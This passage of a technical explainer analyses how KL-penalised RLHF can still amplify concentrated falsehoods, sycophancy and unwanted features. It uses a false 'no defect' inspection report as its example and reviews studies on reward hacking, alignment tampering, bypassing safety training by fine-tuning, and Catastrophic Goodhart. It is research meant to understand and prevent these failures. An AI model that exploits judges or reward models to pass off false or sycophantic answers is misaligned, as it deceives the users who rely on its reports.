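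A per-token limit also allows more total divergence in a longer answer. A limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 20 nats in a 2,000-token report and 200 nats in a 20,000-token report. Twenty nats is enough to make three separate one-in-a-thousand falsehoods appear in 96% of reports. If the total is fixed instead, longer outputs leave less divergence for each token. One experiment has tested this condition by lengthening a model's episodes.

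The earlier guarantee applies to the total KL budget, so to use it a developer has to multiply the charted average by the answer's length. A total budget of 1 nat, which lets the probability of a falsehood rise from one in a thousand to 22%, corresponds to 0.0005 nats per token in a 2,000-token report. The formal wording alone uses twenty times as much. A total limit tight enough to protect the crucial sentence would therefore also forbid a harmless change of style.

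### How the code estimates the divergence

Training code usually estimates each token's divergence from the one token that the model sampled. Two estimators are common, and practitioners call them k1 and k3:

k1 = ln(π/π_ref)

k3 = ln(π/π_ref) + π_ref/π − 1

The estimators k1 and k3 both use the probabilities of the sampled token. k3 adds a term to k1 that averages to zero, so both give the true divergence on average, but k3 is never negative and usually varies less. At the crucial token, k1 is 6.9 when the trained policy writes "no" and −3.1 when it writes "a", while k3 is 5.9 and 18.9. Weighted by how often the policy writes each word, both average 6.4, so the falsehood shows up in either estimator.

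The price of the falsehood depends more on where the code puts the estimate. The plain log ratio that Shah and colleagues recommend subtracting from the reward is k1, and the biased variant common in GRPO adds k3 to the loss. Tang and Munos show that differentiating k3 produces the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), which averages over the reference policy's outputs. The best policy under a forward KL penalty is

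π_rev(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

For the inspection report, this formula gives a falsehood rate of 60% at β = 0.2 and 80% at β = 0.1. Exponential tilting gives 1.2% and 13% at the same weights. The forward KL allows these higher rates because the reference policy almost never writes the falsehood, so an average over its outputs gives almost no weight to how common the falsehood has become. The penalty instead increases as the true sentence becomes rarer. Halving the true sentence's probability adds about 0.69 nats, whether the falsehood's initial probability was one in a thousand or one in a million, and at β = 0.2 the optimal rate is 60% in both cases.

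The calculation is exact here because only one token changes. For longer changes, Tang and Munos point out that adding up k3 losses doesn't give the gradient of any divergence between whole sequences, because the code samples the earlier text from the trained policy. Still, consistent with the theory, Shah and colleagues found that when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, its forward KL from the reference stayed lower with k3 in the loss than with k1 in the reward.

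### Why the text after the false claim can cost almost nothing

A false sentence near the start of a report leaves many tokens still to write. The tilting formula shows how the best policy writes them. Its probability for each next token is

π*(y_t | y_<t) = π_ref(y_t | y_<t) × V(y_≤t) / V(y_<t)

where V is the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways in which the reference policy might finish the text so far, and y_≤t is the text up to and including token t. If the judge's score depends only on the crucial claim, V stops changing once the claim is on the page. From then on the ratio is 1, the trained policy writes exactly as the reference policy would, and the rest of the report adds nothing to the divergence.

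The reference policy can continue from a false claim as if it were true because it predicts each token from everything already written, including its own errors. After "The inspection found no defect", a recommendation to return the vessel to service is a natural continuation.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed how strong this effect can be in models without safety training. They gave two such models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 69% of them, and Gemma-7B to 85%. The models would rarely have begun a refusal themselves, but when the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the models continued the refusal and the rates fell to 2% and 1%.

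Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, call this tendency autoregressive consistency. In their idealised definition, the model's probability for the next token of a given text approaches 1 as the text gets longer. They tested a looser version on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with one refusal and one harmful answer. For two Llama models, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off well below 1, as one would expect when many wordings are possible. This happened for both refusals and harmful answers, so the pattern didn't depend on whether the answer was acceptable.

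The falsehood adds more to the KL divergence when the reference policy tends to correct itself. In the inspection example, the engineer's notes about the crack stay in the prompt while the model writes. A good reference policy might write "no defect" by mistake and then describe a 12-millimetre crack two paragraphs later. If the report would lose its extra reward because of the contradiction, the trained policy has to suppress the description as well.

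Let c be the probability that the reference policy corrects the false claim later in the report. The probability of a false report with no correction is then p(1−c), and the price of producing one every time is

ln(1/p) + ln(1/(1−c))

If the reference policy corrects half of its false claims, the second term is 0.7 nats. If it corrects nine in ten, the term is 2.3 nats and the total rises from 6.9 to 9.2.

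A false claim may also need support elsewhere in the report. The report might have to repeat its conclusion in a summary, leave the crack out of a list of repairs and set a normal date for the next inspection. Suppose there are ten such places, and at each one the reference policy stays consistent with the false claim only half the time. Together they add 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 nats, which doubles the total. If the reference policy stays consistent 90% of the time, they add only 1.1 nats.

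These additions can make a large difference at a fixed β. At β = 0.05, if corrected reports earn no more than accurate ones, a reference policy that corrects nine false claims in ten lowers the rate of uncorrected falsehoods from 96% to 69%. Ten places where the reference is equally likely to produce either of two continuations lower it from 96% to 2%. The average divergence per token remains tiny in every case. Even the doubled total of 13.8 nats is only 0.007 nats per token over the whole report.

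Qi and colleagues trained a model to recover from a bad start, using answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This raised the model's divergence from an untrained model at later tokens and often made its safeguards harder to bypass. Similar training in correcting factual errors could make a reference policy more resistant to false claims, but their experiment tested only refusals.

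Some training code would lose part of this protection. When a false claim increases the divergence at later tokens, the training update for the claim should include that increase. Tang and Munos show that code which differentiates each token's divergence separately leaves out each token's effect on the divergence at later tokens. Their corrected version weights the update at each token by the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end.

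### Evidence that training changes a few tokens

Researchers have measured where training changes a model's refusals of harmful requests and its mathematical reasoning. These studies test whether a large change in behaviour can come from a small number of tokens, though they don't measure deception.

In the work on refusals, Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with the same models before safety training, at each token of a set of harmful answers. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Those answers came from another model, so the measurements don't sum to the KL divergence in the chain rule. A second experiment used the trained model's own outputs. The researchers fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama model on 100 harmful examples and measured its divergence from the original model. After six updates, the share of harmful requests it answered rose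 from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the divergence was again much larger at the early tokens.

Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that when a model is already nearly certain of the next token, a small change to its parameters barely affects that token's probability, so the token contributes little to the gradient. Training on refusals therefore mainly changes the opening words, and the model continues from them much as it would have before training. Their proof covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and it assumes the idealised version of autoregressive consistency.

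The most detailed measurements concern reasoning. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compares a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One version used DAPO without a KL penalty, and the other, called SimpleRL, used GRPO. The team took the trained models' answers to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and compared the base and trained next-token distributions at every position. The distributions were almost the same at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. On average, the changes were largest near the start of an answer, with a smaller rise near the end. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions.

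The team measured change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. It is good for finding the tokens that changed, but not for estimating the KL divergence at those tokens. For the crucial token in the inspection report, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.60 nats whether the falsehood's original probability was one in a thousand or one in a million, while the KL divergence is 6.4 nats in the first case and 13 in the second.

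The team then tested whether the few changed tokens accounted for the improvement in accuracy. In one experiment, the base model wrote the answer, but the trained model chose the token wherever the two distributions differed by more than a threshold. In the reverse experiment, the trained model wrote and the base model chose at those positions. The table counts only swaps that changed the token.

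| Test | Training | Model writing most of the answer | Tokens swapped per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Trained | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
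| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Trained | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Trained | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

With SimpleRL, a few dozen tokens were enough to gain or lose the whole benefit of training. The base model's replacement tokens were mostly reasonable, so a reader checking them one at a time would probably have missed the fault. Training also tended to promote tokens that were already likely under the base model. At positions with large changes, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL.

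These results are only partly comparable to a single false sentence, because accuracy changed gradually as the team allowed more swaps, so the gains came from many decisions spread through the answer. DAPO's larger gains needed hundreds of swaps. A false "no defect" is a more concentrated change than any the team measured. The reference policy may also rank it much lower than most of the words that training promoted.

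In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) describe a small experiment that comes closer to showing a single token deciding the outcome. They trained an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to add numbers step by step, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add longer numbers than it had seen. Success depended on a few critical tokens, at the steps where the model had to process an extra digit. When it got one of these wrong, it never recovered to reach the correct answer.

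The model's probability of choosing correctly at those tokens often fell back to its starting level, probably because of the standard KL penalty. Training worked better when the researchers reduced the penalty wherever the original model was uncertain. This supports the view that a penalty applied to every token can restrain the model at a decisive one, even if that token barely affects the average, although in this task the penalty held the model back from correct answers.

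In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse theoretically which part of its response a model will change under a summed penalty. They study training without known answers, in which a model answers each question several times and is rewarded when its final answer matches the most common one. The model can get this reward by solving the problem or by giving the same final answer to every problem. The k3 penalty is zero for unchanged tokens and positive for changed ones, so their lemma compares rewriting the reasoning, which incurs the penalty at many tokens, with changing the final answer, which incurs it at only a few. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, they conclude that training will favour changing the answer alone.

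In their experiments, training with majority-vote rewards often raised accuracy at first and then sharply reduced it, as the model began to give the same final answer to different questions. Training became stable after they replaced the majority vote with a graded measure of agreement and excluded the answer tokens from the updates, so that the model could raise its reward only by changing its reasoning. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the revised method averaged 43.3% accuracy over nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for the best checkpoint under majority voting and 43.9% for training with the true answers.

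The lemma is an informal comparison, and it fails when the reasoning has already settled the answer. Suppose the reference policy's reasoning leads to 42 in 95% of attempts and to 17 in the other 5%, and that after reasoning its way to 42, it writes 17 with probability one in a million. Forcing the answer 17 at the last step adds about 13 nats of KL divergence on average. Choosing the reasoning that leads to 17 adds only ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats, even though it changes tokens much earlier.

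A false inspection report can work the same way. If the report has already described the crack, writing "no defect" in the conclusion adds a lot of divergence, and the false report with the least divergence may be one that never mentions the crack. The divergence then occurs at the tokens where the description would have started, and the conclusion adds almost no more.

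## When does the reward favour the falsehood over the truth?

The reward favours a falsehood when, among the answers the reference policy already writes, the false ones tend to score higher than the true ones. Exponential tilting has no bias towards lies, and it amplifies honesty when the true answers score higher. If the judge's two scores in the inspection example were swapped, the best policy at β = 0.1 would write a false report about seven times in a million, down from once in a thousand.

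In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out what determines whether optimisation increases or decreases sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse the user's beliefs even when they are false. Their theorems about optimisation apply to any feature of an answer, not only sycophancy.

### Covariance with the exponential weight

Let g(y) be 1 if output y contains the falsehood and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of g under a policy is the falsehood rate. Under the tilted policy, that average is

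E_{π*}[g] = E_{π_ref}[ g exp(r/β) ] / Z

where Z is the reference policy's average of exp(r/β). Subtracting the reference policy's own falsehood rate from both sides gives

E_{π*}[g] − E_{π_ref}[g] = Cov_{π_ref}( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z

Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty weight, so their formula has exp(βr) where this one has exp(r/β). The covariance is positive when false outputs have above-average exponential weights. It depends only on the reference policy's outputs and their rewards, so a developer could in principle estimate it before training.

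In the inspection example at β = 0.1, the weight exp(r/β) is 8,103 for a false report and 55 for an accurate one. The covariance is 8.04 and Z is 62.7, so the falsehood rate rises by 8.04/62.7 = 0.128, from 0.1% to 13%. This matches the result from the odds rule.

For a feature that is either present or absent, the formula becomes

change in rate = p(1−p) (m_f − m_t) / Z

where p is the reference policy's falsehood rate, m_f is the average of exp(r/β) over false outputs, and m_t is the average over true ones. The falsehood becomes more common exactly when m_f is larger than m_t, and its odds rise by a factor of m_f/m_t.

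The factor p(1−p) is close to zero when the reference policy almost never makes the false statement. Shapira and colleagues infer that a reference policy confident in its own knowledge effectively eliminates the amplification, but this is true only while optimisation is fairly weak. In the inspection example, p(1−p) is only 0.001, but at β = 0.05 the formula multiplies it by about 957, so the falsehood rate still reaches 96%.

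### Weak optimisation follows the average, strong optimisation the extremes

When β is large compared with the differences in reward, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The change in the falsehood rate is then approximately

p(1−p) × (mean reward gap) / β

The mean reward gap is the average reward of the false outputs minus the average reward of the true ones. At β = 5, the approximation based on this gap correctly predicts that the falsehood rate in the inspection example will rise from 0.10% to 0.11%. At β = 0.05, it predicts a rate of 1.1%, but the true rate is 96%.

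The approximation can also get the direction wrong. Suppose the judge gives every accurate report 0.6. It gives 99% of false reports 0.4, but the other 1% are so well written that they score 1.0. False reports then average 0.406, so the mean reward gap is −0.19, and weak optimisation makes false reports rarer.

| β | Odds of a false report multiplied by | Falsehood rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.083% |
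| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.044% |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.068% |
| 0.05 | 30 | 2.9% |
| 0.03 | 6,200 | 86% |

When β is above about 0.09, training with this judge makes the model more honest than the reference policy. Below that, the well-written false reports account for most of m_f, even though the reference policy produces only one of them in every 100,000 reports. A developer who tested the judge at β = 0.2, or compared the average scores of a few hundred true and false reports, would conclude that the judge rewards accuracy.

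Shapira and colleagues give an example in which weak optimisation favours agreement and strong optimisation favours correction. All agreeing answers earn a reward of 1, most corrections earn 0, and a few corrections earn much more than 1. Strong optimisation favours whichever class contains the highest scores, unless those answers are too rare to outweigh the rest, so it doesn't always favour the falsehood.

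A similar result has been proved for best-of-n sampling. If no two answers have the same score, the change in the falsehood rate is n times the covariance between g and U^(n−1), where U is the share of the reference policy's outputs that score no higher than the given one. When n is large, only answers near the top of the ranking have much weight, so best-of-n can also switch between raising and lowering the falsehood rate as n grows.

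### How raters' comparisons create a reward gap

The Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to fit a reward model to people's comparisons, assumes that the difference between two answers' rewards is the log odds that a rater prefers one to the other:

r(y) − r(y′) = ln[ P(y preferred) / P(y′ preferred) ]

Shapira and colleagues prove that if the raters' preferences fit this model, the mean reward gap equals the log odds that raters prefer a false answer to a true one, averaged over every pair with one of each. Comparisons between two false answers or two true ones do not affect the gap.

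A modest bias among raters is enough to produce the reward gap in the inspection example. If raters prefer the false report 62% of the time, the reward model learns to score it about 0.5 higher than the true one, since ln(0.62/0.38) is 0.49. At β = 0.05, the best policy then gives the false report about 95% of the time. The calculation assumes unlimited comparison data and a reward model flexible enough to fit it.

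False reports can win most of these comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose 90% of false reports beat an accurate one 60% of the time, while the other 10% contradict themselves so badly that they lose 999 times in 1,000. False reports then win 54% of comparisons, but the heavy losses pull their mean reward 0.33 below that of an accurate report. Tilting still favours false reports overall, because it discards the self-contradictory ones and amplifies the others. At β = 0.1, the odds of a false report rise about 52-fold.

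Real preferences may not fit any single scale of scores. Shapira and colleagues show with a four-answer example that the raters' average bias and the learned reward gap can then have opposite signs. They also prove that the gap is still positive if the raters' bias towards the false answer is large enough compared with the reward model's fitting error.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might prefer agreement to accuracy because it seems kinder to the user or because they share the user's mistaken belief. If shared mistaken beliefs are an important cause, reward models should become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The researchers offer this as a conjecture and don't test it.

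### Reward models and mistaken users

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions from SycophancyEval, a public test set in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes.

The researchers generated 128 answers to each prompt, 64 under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to be accurate and correct any mistake. They scored the answers with public reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar across reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer instead of suggesting one.

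The researchers then divided the prompts by the sign of this gap and applied best-of-n sampling to a separate model. As n increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less so on those with a negative gap, as the theory predicts. A version of that model trained further with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, was more sycophantic than the original, but this comparison involves only one pair of models and doesn't isolate the cause.

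The two instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that reward models might give higher scores to an assertive or encouraging tone, or to less hedging, and that they didn't control for length or sentiment. The 30% to 40% figure is therefore an uncertain estimate of how often reward models favour agreement itself. Rewarding a style is no safer, though, if the model's false answers tend to have that style.

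### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops optimisation from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief:

λ = β ln( m_f / m_t )

If m_f is already smaller than m_t, the penalty is zero. Otherwise, it returns the rate of agreement to its value under the reference policy. Of the policies that don't exceed that rate, the corrected one has the smallest KL divergence from the policy that training would produce without the penalty.

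In the original inspection example, λ is 0.5, which cancels the judge's preference for the false report. The example with a few very well-written false reports shows a limitation of this penalty. At β = 0.05, a penalty of 0.17 would return the overall falsehood rate to one in a thousand. But it lowers the reward of every false report equally, so the ones the judge finds most convincing would still displace the rest, growing from 1% of false reports to more than 99.9%.

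The greater difficulty is that the penalty needs a detector to identify bad answers during training. For sycophancy, the detector has to identify answers that endorse the user's belief, and the developer has to know which prompts contain a false belief. Shapira and colleagues note that users often imply their views and that a detector may have difficulty distinguishing neutrality from mild endorsement. They also warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors.

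Even a small detection error rate can undo much of the penalty's benefit. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the false inspection reports and misses the other 1%. The missed reports start at one in 100,000, but they keep their full reward advantage of 0.5. At β = 0.05, tilting multiplies their odds by 22,026, and the overall falsehood rate rises to 18%. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because it doesn't apply to the missed reports.

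Shapira and colleagues didn't test their correction, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

### Alignment tampering

Training can amplify a bad feature that the judge has no preference for, if the feature tends to appear in the model's better answers. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) demonstrates this with a model whose own outputs bias the data used to train it. The word "tampering" doesn't imply that the model intends anything.

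Researchers trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B to write two kinds of answers to prompts containing the phrase "can you". About half the answers were meant to be helpful and safe and to mention AI repeatedly, whatever the topic. The rest were meant to be poor or harmful, with no mention of AI. GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the model's answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a training pair.

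In 41% of pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, while in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%. Yet when GPT-4.1 compared answers with similar content, it chose the one without the keyword 79% of the time. The reward model trained on its rankings favoured the answer with the keyword in 77% of matched pairs.

Optimising the model with either PPO or direct preference optimisation increased the share of answers mentioning AI from 19% to 100%. Best-of-n sampling raised it from 20% to 60% at n = 16, where the KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed 1.84 nats. The PPO runs used a KL weight of only 0.001, so they don't show whether a stronger penalty would have prevented the change.

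Replacing the biased reward model didn't solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four independent reward models, all of which scored matched answers higher without the keyword, but best-of-n sampling still amplified the keyword. One of them, Skywork-Reward, gave matched answers an average score of 3.2 with the keyword and 7.7 without it. But among the trained model's own answers, those with the keyword scored −6.3 and those without it scored −37.4, because the answers without it were much worse.

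This result shows why the covariance must be computed from the reference policy's own outputs. An audit that changes only one sentence measures the judge's preference for that sentence, but tilting also responds to whatever usually accompanies it. If a model's false inspection reports are clearer than its accurate ones, a judge who rewards clarity will make false reports more common, even if the judge would mark down a false finding in an otherwise identical report.

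Best-of-n with 16 samples raised the keyword's frequency from 11% to 33% when answers containing it were only slightly better than those without it, but didn't raise it when the two were about equally good. The effect didn't require the trigger phrase, and it also appeared with nine other biases, including promotion of Tesla and statements about the model's own preservation.

The biased data could also affect models that Hahm and colleagues had not trained to link the keyword with quality. PPO with reward models trained on that data raised the keyword's frequency from 10% to 21% in one such model and from 11% to 15% in another. In a separate test, best-of-n sampling amplified the keyword when only 5% of the preference pairs linked it with quality.

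Methods designed to make reward models more robust reduced the bias only by giving up much of the improvement in quality. Two of them limited the keyword to 59% and 67% of answers, but their models beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With a third method, the keyword appeared in 100% of answers and the model won more than 90% of comparisons.

Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the association into their model, and they leave open whether ordinary training would produce one as strong. Their experiments also didn't involve false statements. But they show that a judge who ranks answers sensibly can still provide a reward that amplifies an unwanted feature.

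### What makes a falsehood persuasive to a judge?

A judge may reward a false answer because checking it would take too much effort. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing answers from AI systems that can search the web. For about 800 of the conversations, they used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims. Users' votes were associated almost as strongly with the number of irrelevant citations (a coefficient of 0.273) as with the number of supporting ones (0.285). The analysis is correlational, but it suggests that many users rewarded citations without opening them.

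Expert judges seem harder to persuade in this way. Researchers comparing answers to scientific questions on the *SciArena* platform (2025) clearly preferred citations that supported the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from the same platform and found that researchers preferred fewer citations overall, but from a wider range of sources. In a smaller dataset, experts also penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists. Judges in both datasets could consult the sources, but they also had more expertise than the general public, so access alone may not explain the difference.

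A false answer can also earn a higher score by fitting what the judge already believes. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people who discussed or imagined personal conflicts. Participants gave higher quality ratings to replies that took their side, and trusted the AI more, even in scenarios where online readers had judged that side to be in the wrong. The preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports quality ratings 9% higher for these replies in each of two experiments. These were moral judgements, so the results may not apply directly to factual claims.

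People can prefer an agreeable AI for reasons other than the quality of its advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. However, *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that perceived warmth peaked at moderate support and usually fell when replies became openly flattering, so a balanced-sounding falsehood may score better than an effusive one.

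An accurate answer can score lower when it raises unwelcome doubts. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions and asked 200 people to discuss policy questions with it. On a separate test in which a simulated user challenged the model, the version told to put accuracy first kept to the right answer more often than the version without special instructions, with 82% accuracy against 60%. But participants rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version at 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 4.4 for the uninstructed one. They lost confidence in their own opinion in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 4% with the other. Naveed and Fain can't say whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the model expressed it, and they measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks.

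None of these experiments tested the effect of removing a caveat from an otherwise accurate answer. If judges do reward such omissions, a KL penalty may do little to prevent them, because even a careful reference policy sometimes leaves a warning out. Suppose it omits a needed warning in one answer in 20. Omitting the warning every time then gives a KL divergence of 3.0 nats, compared with 6.9 for always stating a falsehood that the reference policy states once in 1,000 answers. At β = 0.05, the omission becomes the more common answer once the judge scores it more than 0.15 above the answer with the warning. The corresponding threshold for the falsehood is 0.35.

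## How much harm can fit inside a small divergence?

A small KL divergence can allow a lot of harm because it depends only on how probabilities change, not on what happens when someone believes the output. Suppose the reference policy gives the wrong inspection date in one report in 1,000 and falsely writes "no defect" just as rarely. Making either mistake in every report adds 6.9 nats of divergence. A wrong date might cost $100 in clerical work, while a false "no defect" costs $10 million on average. A KL limit of 1 nat allows either mistake in 22% of reports, for an expected loss per report of $22 from wrong dates or $2.2 million from false "no defect" statements.

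Let L(y) be the average loss when readers act on output y. Under the reference policy, false all-clears produce an expected loss of 0.001 × $10 million, or $10,000 per report.

### When the loss has a ceiling

If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits how much its average can rise:

E_π[L] − E_{π_ref}[L] ≤ √( KL(π‖π_ref) / 2 )

The inequality limits how much the two policies can differ in the probability they give to any event. The average of a loss between 0 and 1 can't rise by more than the largest such difference. For losses of up to $10 million, the developer multiplies the right side of the inequality by $10 million. The table compares this limit with the largest possible rise in the inspection example.

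| KL divergence (nats) | Pinsker's limit on the rise | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | $71,000 | $4,800 |
| 0.01 | $707,000 | $72,000 |
| 1 | $7.1 million | $2.2 million |

Pinsker's limit is loose here because it has to hold for events of any reference probability. It is nearly exact for an event that the reference policy produces half the time. Small budgets are less reassuring than they look because the limit scales with the square root of the divergence, so reducing the divergence by a factor of 100 reduces the limit only by a factor of 10. Above 2 nats, the limit exceeds 1, the largest possible change in probability, and gives no information.

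The limit is also proportional to the largest possible loss. If a vessel failure could cost $10 billion, every figure in the middle column becomes a thousand times larger, however unlikely that loss is. Mroueh derives the same kind of bound for rewards but notes that most reward models have no maximum score.

### Losses without a ceiling

A more general bound follows from the identity behind exponential tilting, J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*), with the loss in place of the reward. The last term is never positive, so J(π) is at most β ln Z. Writing 1/s for β and rearranging gives the Donsker–Varadhan bound:

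E_π[L] ≤ { KL(π‖π_ref) + ln E_{π_ref}[ exp(sL) ] } / s

This limit holds for every positive s, so the developer can choose the s that makes it lowest. For the inspection example, with a 1-nat budget and losses in units of $10 million, that value is s = 5.65. It gives a limit of 0.221 units, or $2.2 million, which is exactly the largest possible expected loss.

*Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) studies the same problem in finance, where the reference is a model of market risks that may be wrong. It shows that the worst distribution within a given KL divergence of the reference is usually the reference with each outcome reweighted by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss. If the loss has a maximum and the allowed divergence is large enough, the worst distribution produces only outcomes with that maximum loss.

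The bound is useful only if the reference average of exp(sL) is finite for some positive s, which depends on how quickly large losses become rare. A distribution has a light tail if the probability of exceeding x falls at least as fast as some exponential e^(−ax) with a > 0, as it does for normal and exponential distributions. It has a heavy tail if that probability falls more slowly than every such exponential, as it does for lognormal and power-law distributions. If the losses have a heavy tail, the average of exp(sL) is infinite for every positive s.

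Suppose false reports still cost $10 million on average under the reference policy, but some cost far more than others. The expected loss under the reference policy stays at $10,000 per report, but the worst case at 1 nat changes greatly.

| Loss from a false report | Worst expected loss per report at 1 nat |
|---|---|
| Always $10 million | $2.2 million |
| Exponential distribution, average $10 million | $10.6 million |
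| Power-law distribution, average $10 million | No limit |

In the exponential case, the worst policy writes false reports only 3.2% of the time, but it favours the most damaging ones, which cost $331 million on average.

The last row follows from a theorem of Breuer and Csiszár. If the average of exp(sL) is infinite for every positive s, the worst expected loss is infinite for any KL budget above zero. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, show that even the smallest KL budget around a lognormal model of losses allows alternatives with an infinite average loss. They consider this too pessimistic for practical risk analysis and propose other divergences. They also note that tails are hard to estimate from limited data, so a developer may not know which row of the table applies.

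These worst cases require a policy that can select the most damaging false reports through their wording, for example by also recommending a higher operating pressure. If the size of the loss depends only on later events that the wording doesn't affect, every false report has the same average loss of $10 million, and the limit is again $2.2 million, however heavy the tail of individual accident losses.

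### Catastrophic Goodhart

The same mathematics applies when the reward has a heavy tail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward U, the score that training optimises, as true utility V plus an error X. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail and a finite average under the reference policy, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. If utility has a light tail, the Donsker–Varadhan bound limits how much its average can rise, and that limit falls to zero as the divergence does. A policy can therefore have an enormous average proxy reward and almost no divergence while being no more useful than the reference policy.

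The proof moves a tiny amount of probability far into the tail:

1. Choose a high reward t and a constant c.
2. Raise the total probability of outputs with rewards above t to c/t, scaling them all by the same factor.
3. Scale down all other outputs so that the probabilities still sum to 1.

The promoted outputs have probability c/t and rewards above t, so they add roughly c or more to the average. The KL divergence is approximately

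(c/t) × ln[ (c/t) / P(U > t) ]

where P(U > t) is the reference policy's probability of a reward above t. With a heavy tail, ln[1/P(U > t)] grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t and cancels the 1/t. The table shows the divergence for c = 10, using a power-law tail with P(U > t) = t^(−3) and an exponential tail with P(U > t) = e^(−t).

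| Threshold t | New probability above t | KL with power-law tail (nats) | KL with exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the average reward under the power law rises by more than 10, but only about one output in 100,000 comes from the promoted group. Someone reading a few thousand samples would probably see no difference from the reference policy. If slightly more probability is moved, such as t^(−0.8) instead of c/t, the average reward grows without limit as t grows, while the divergence still shrinks to zero.

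The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. With a fixed β and a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite, so the objective has no maximum for training to approach. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow during training, perhaps along with utility. They are more concerned about training with a capped or targeted KL divergence, where a policy could give up quality to make its errors more extreme. Training also can't reinforce an extreme output until it samples one, and a reward of a million would stand out in the logs.

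Kwa and colleagues also prove that lowering β raises average utility without limit if utility and error are independent, both have light tails, and utility has no upper limit. This can fail when utility and error are not independent. In one of their counterexamples, utility is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the judge makes large errors only on outputs with utility between −1 and 1. Strong selection for the proxy reward then favours outputs in that range, so average utility can't grow past 1.

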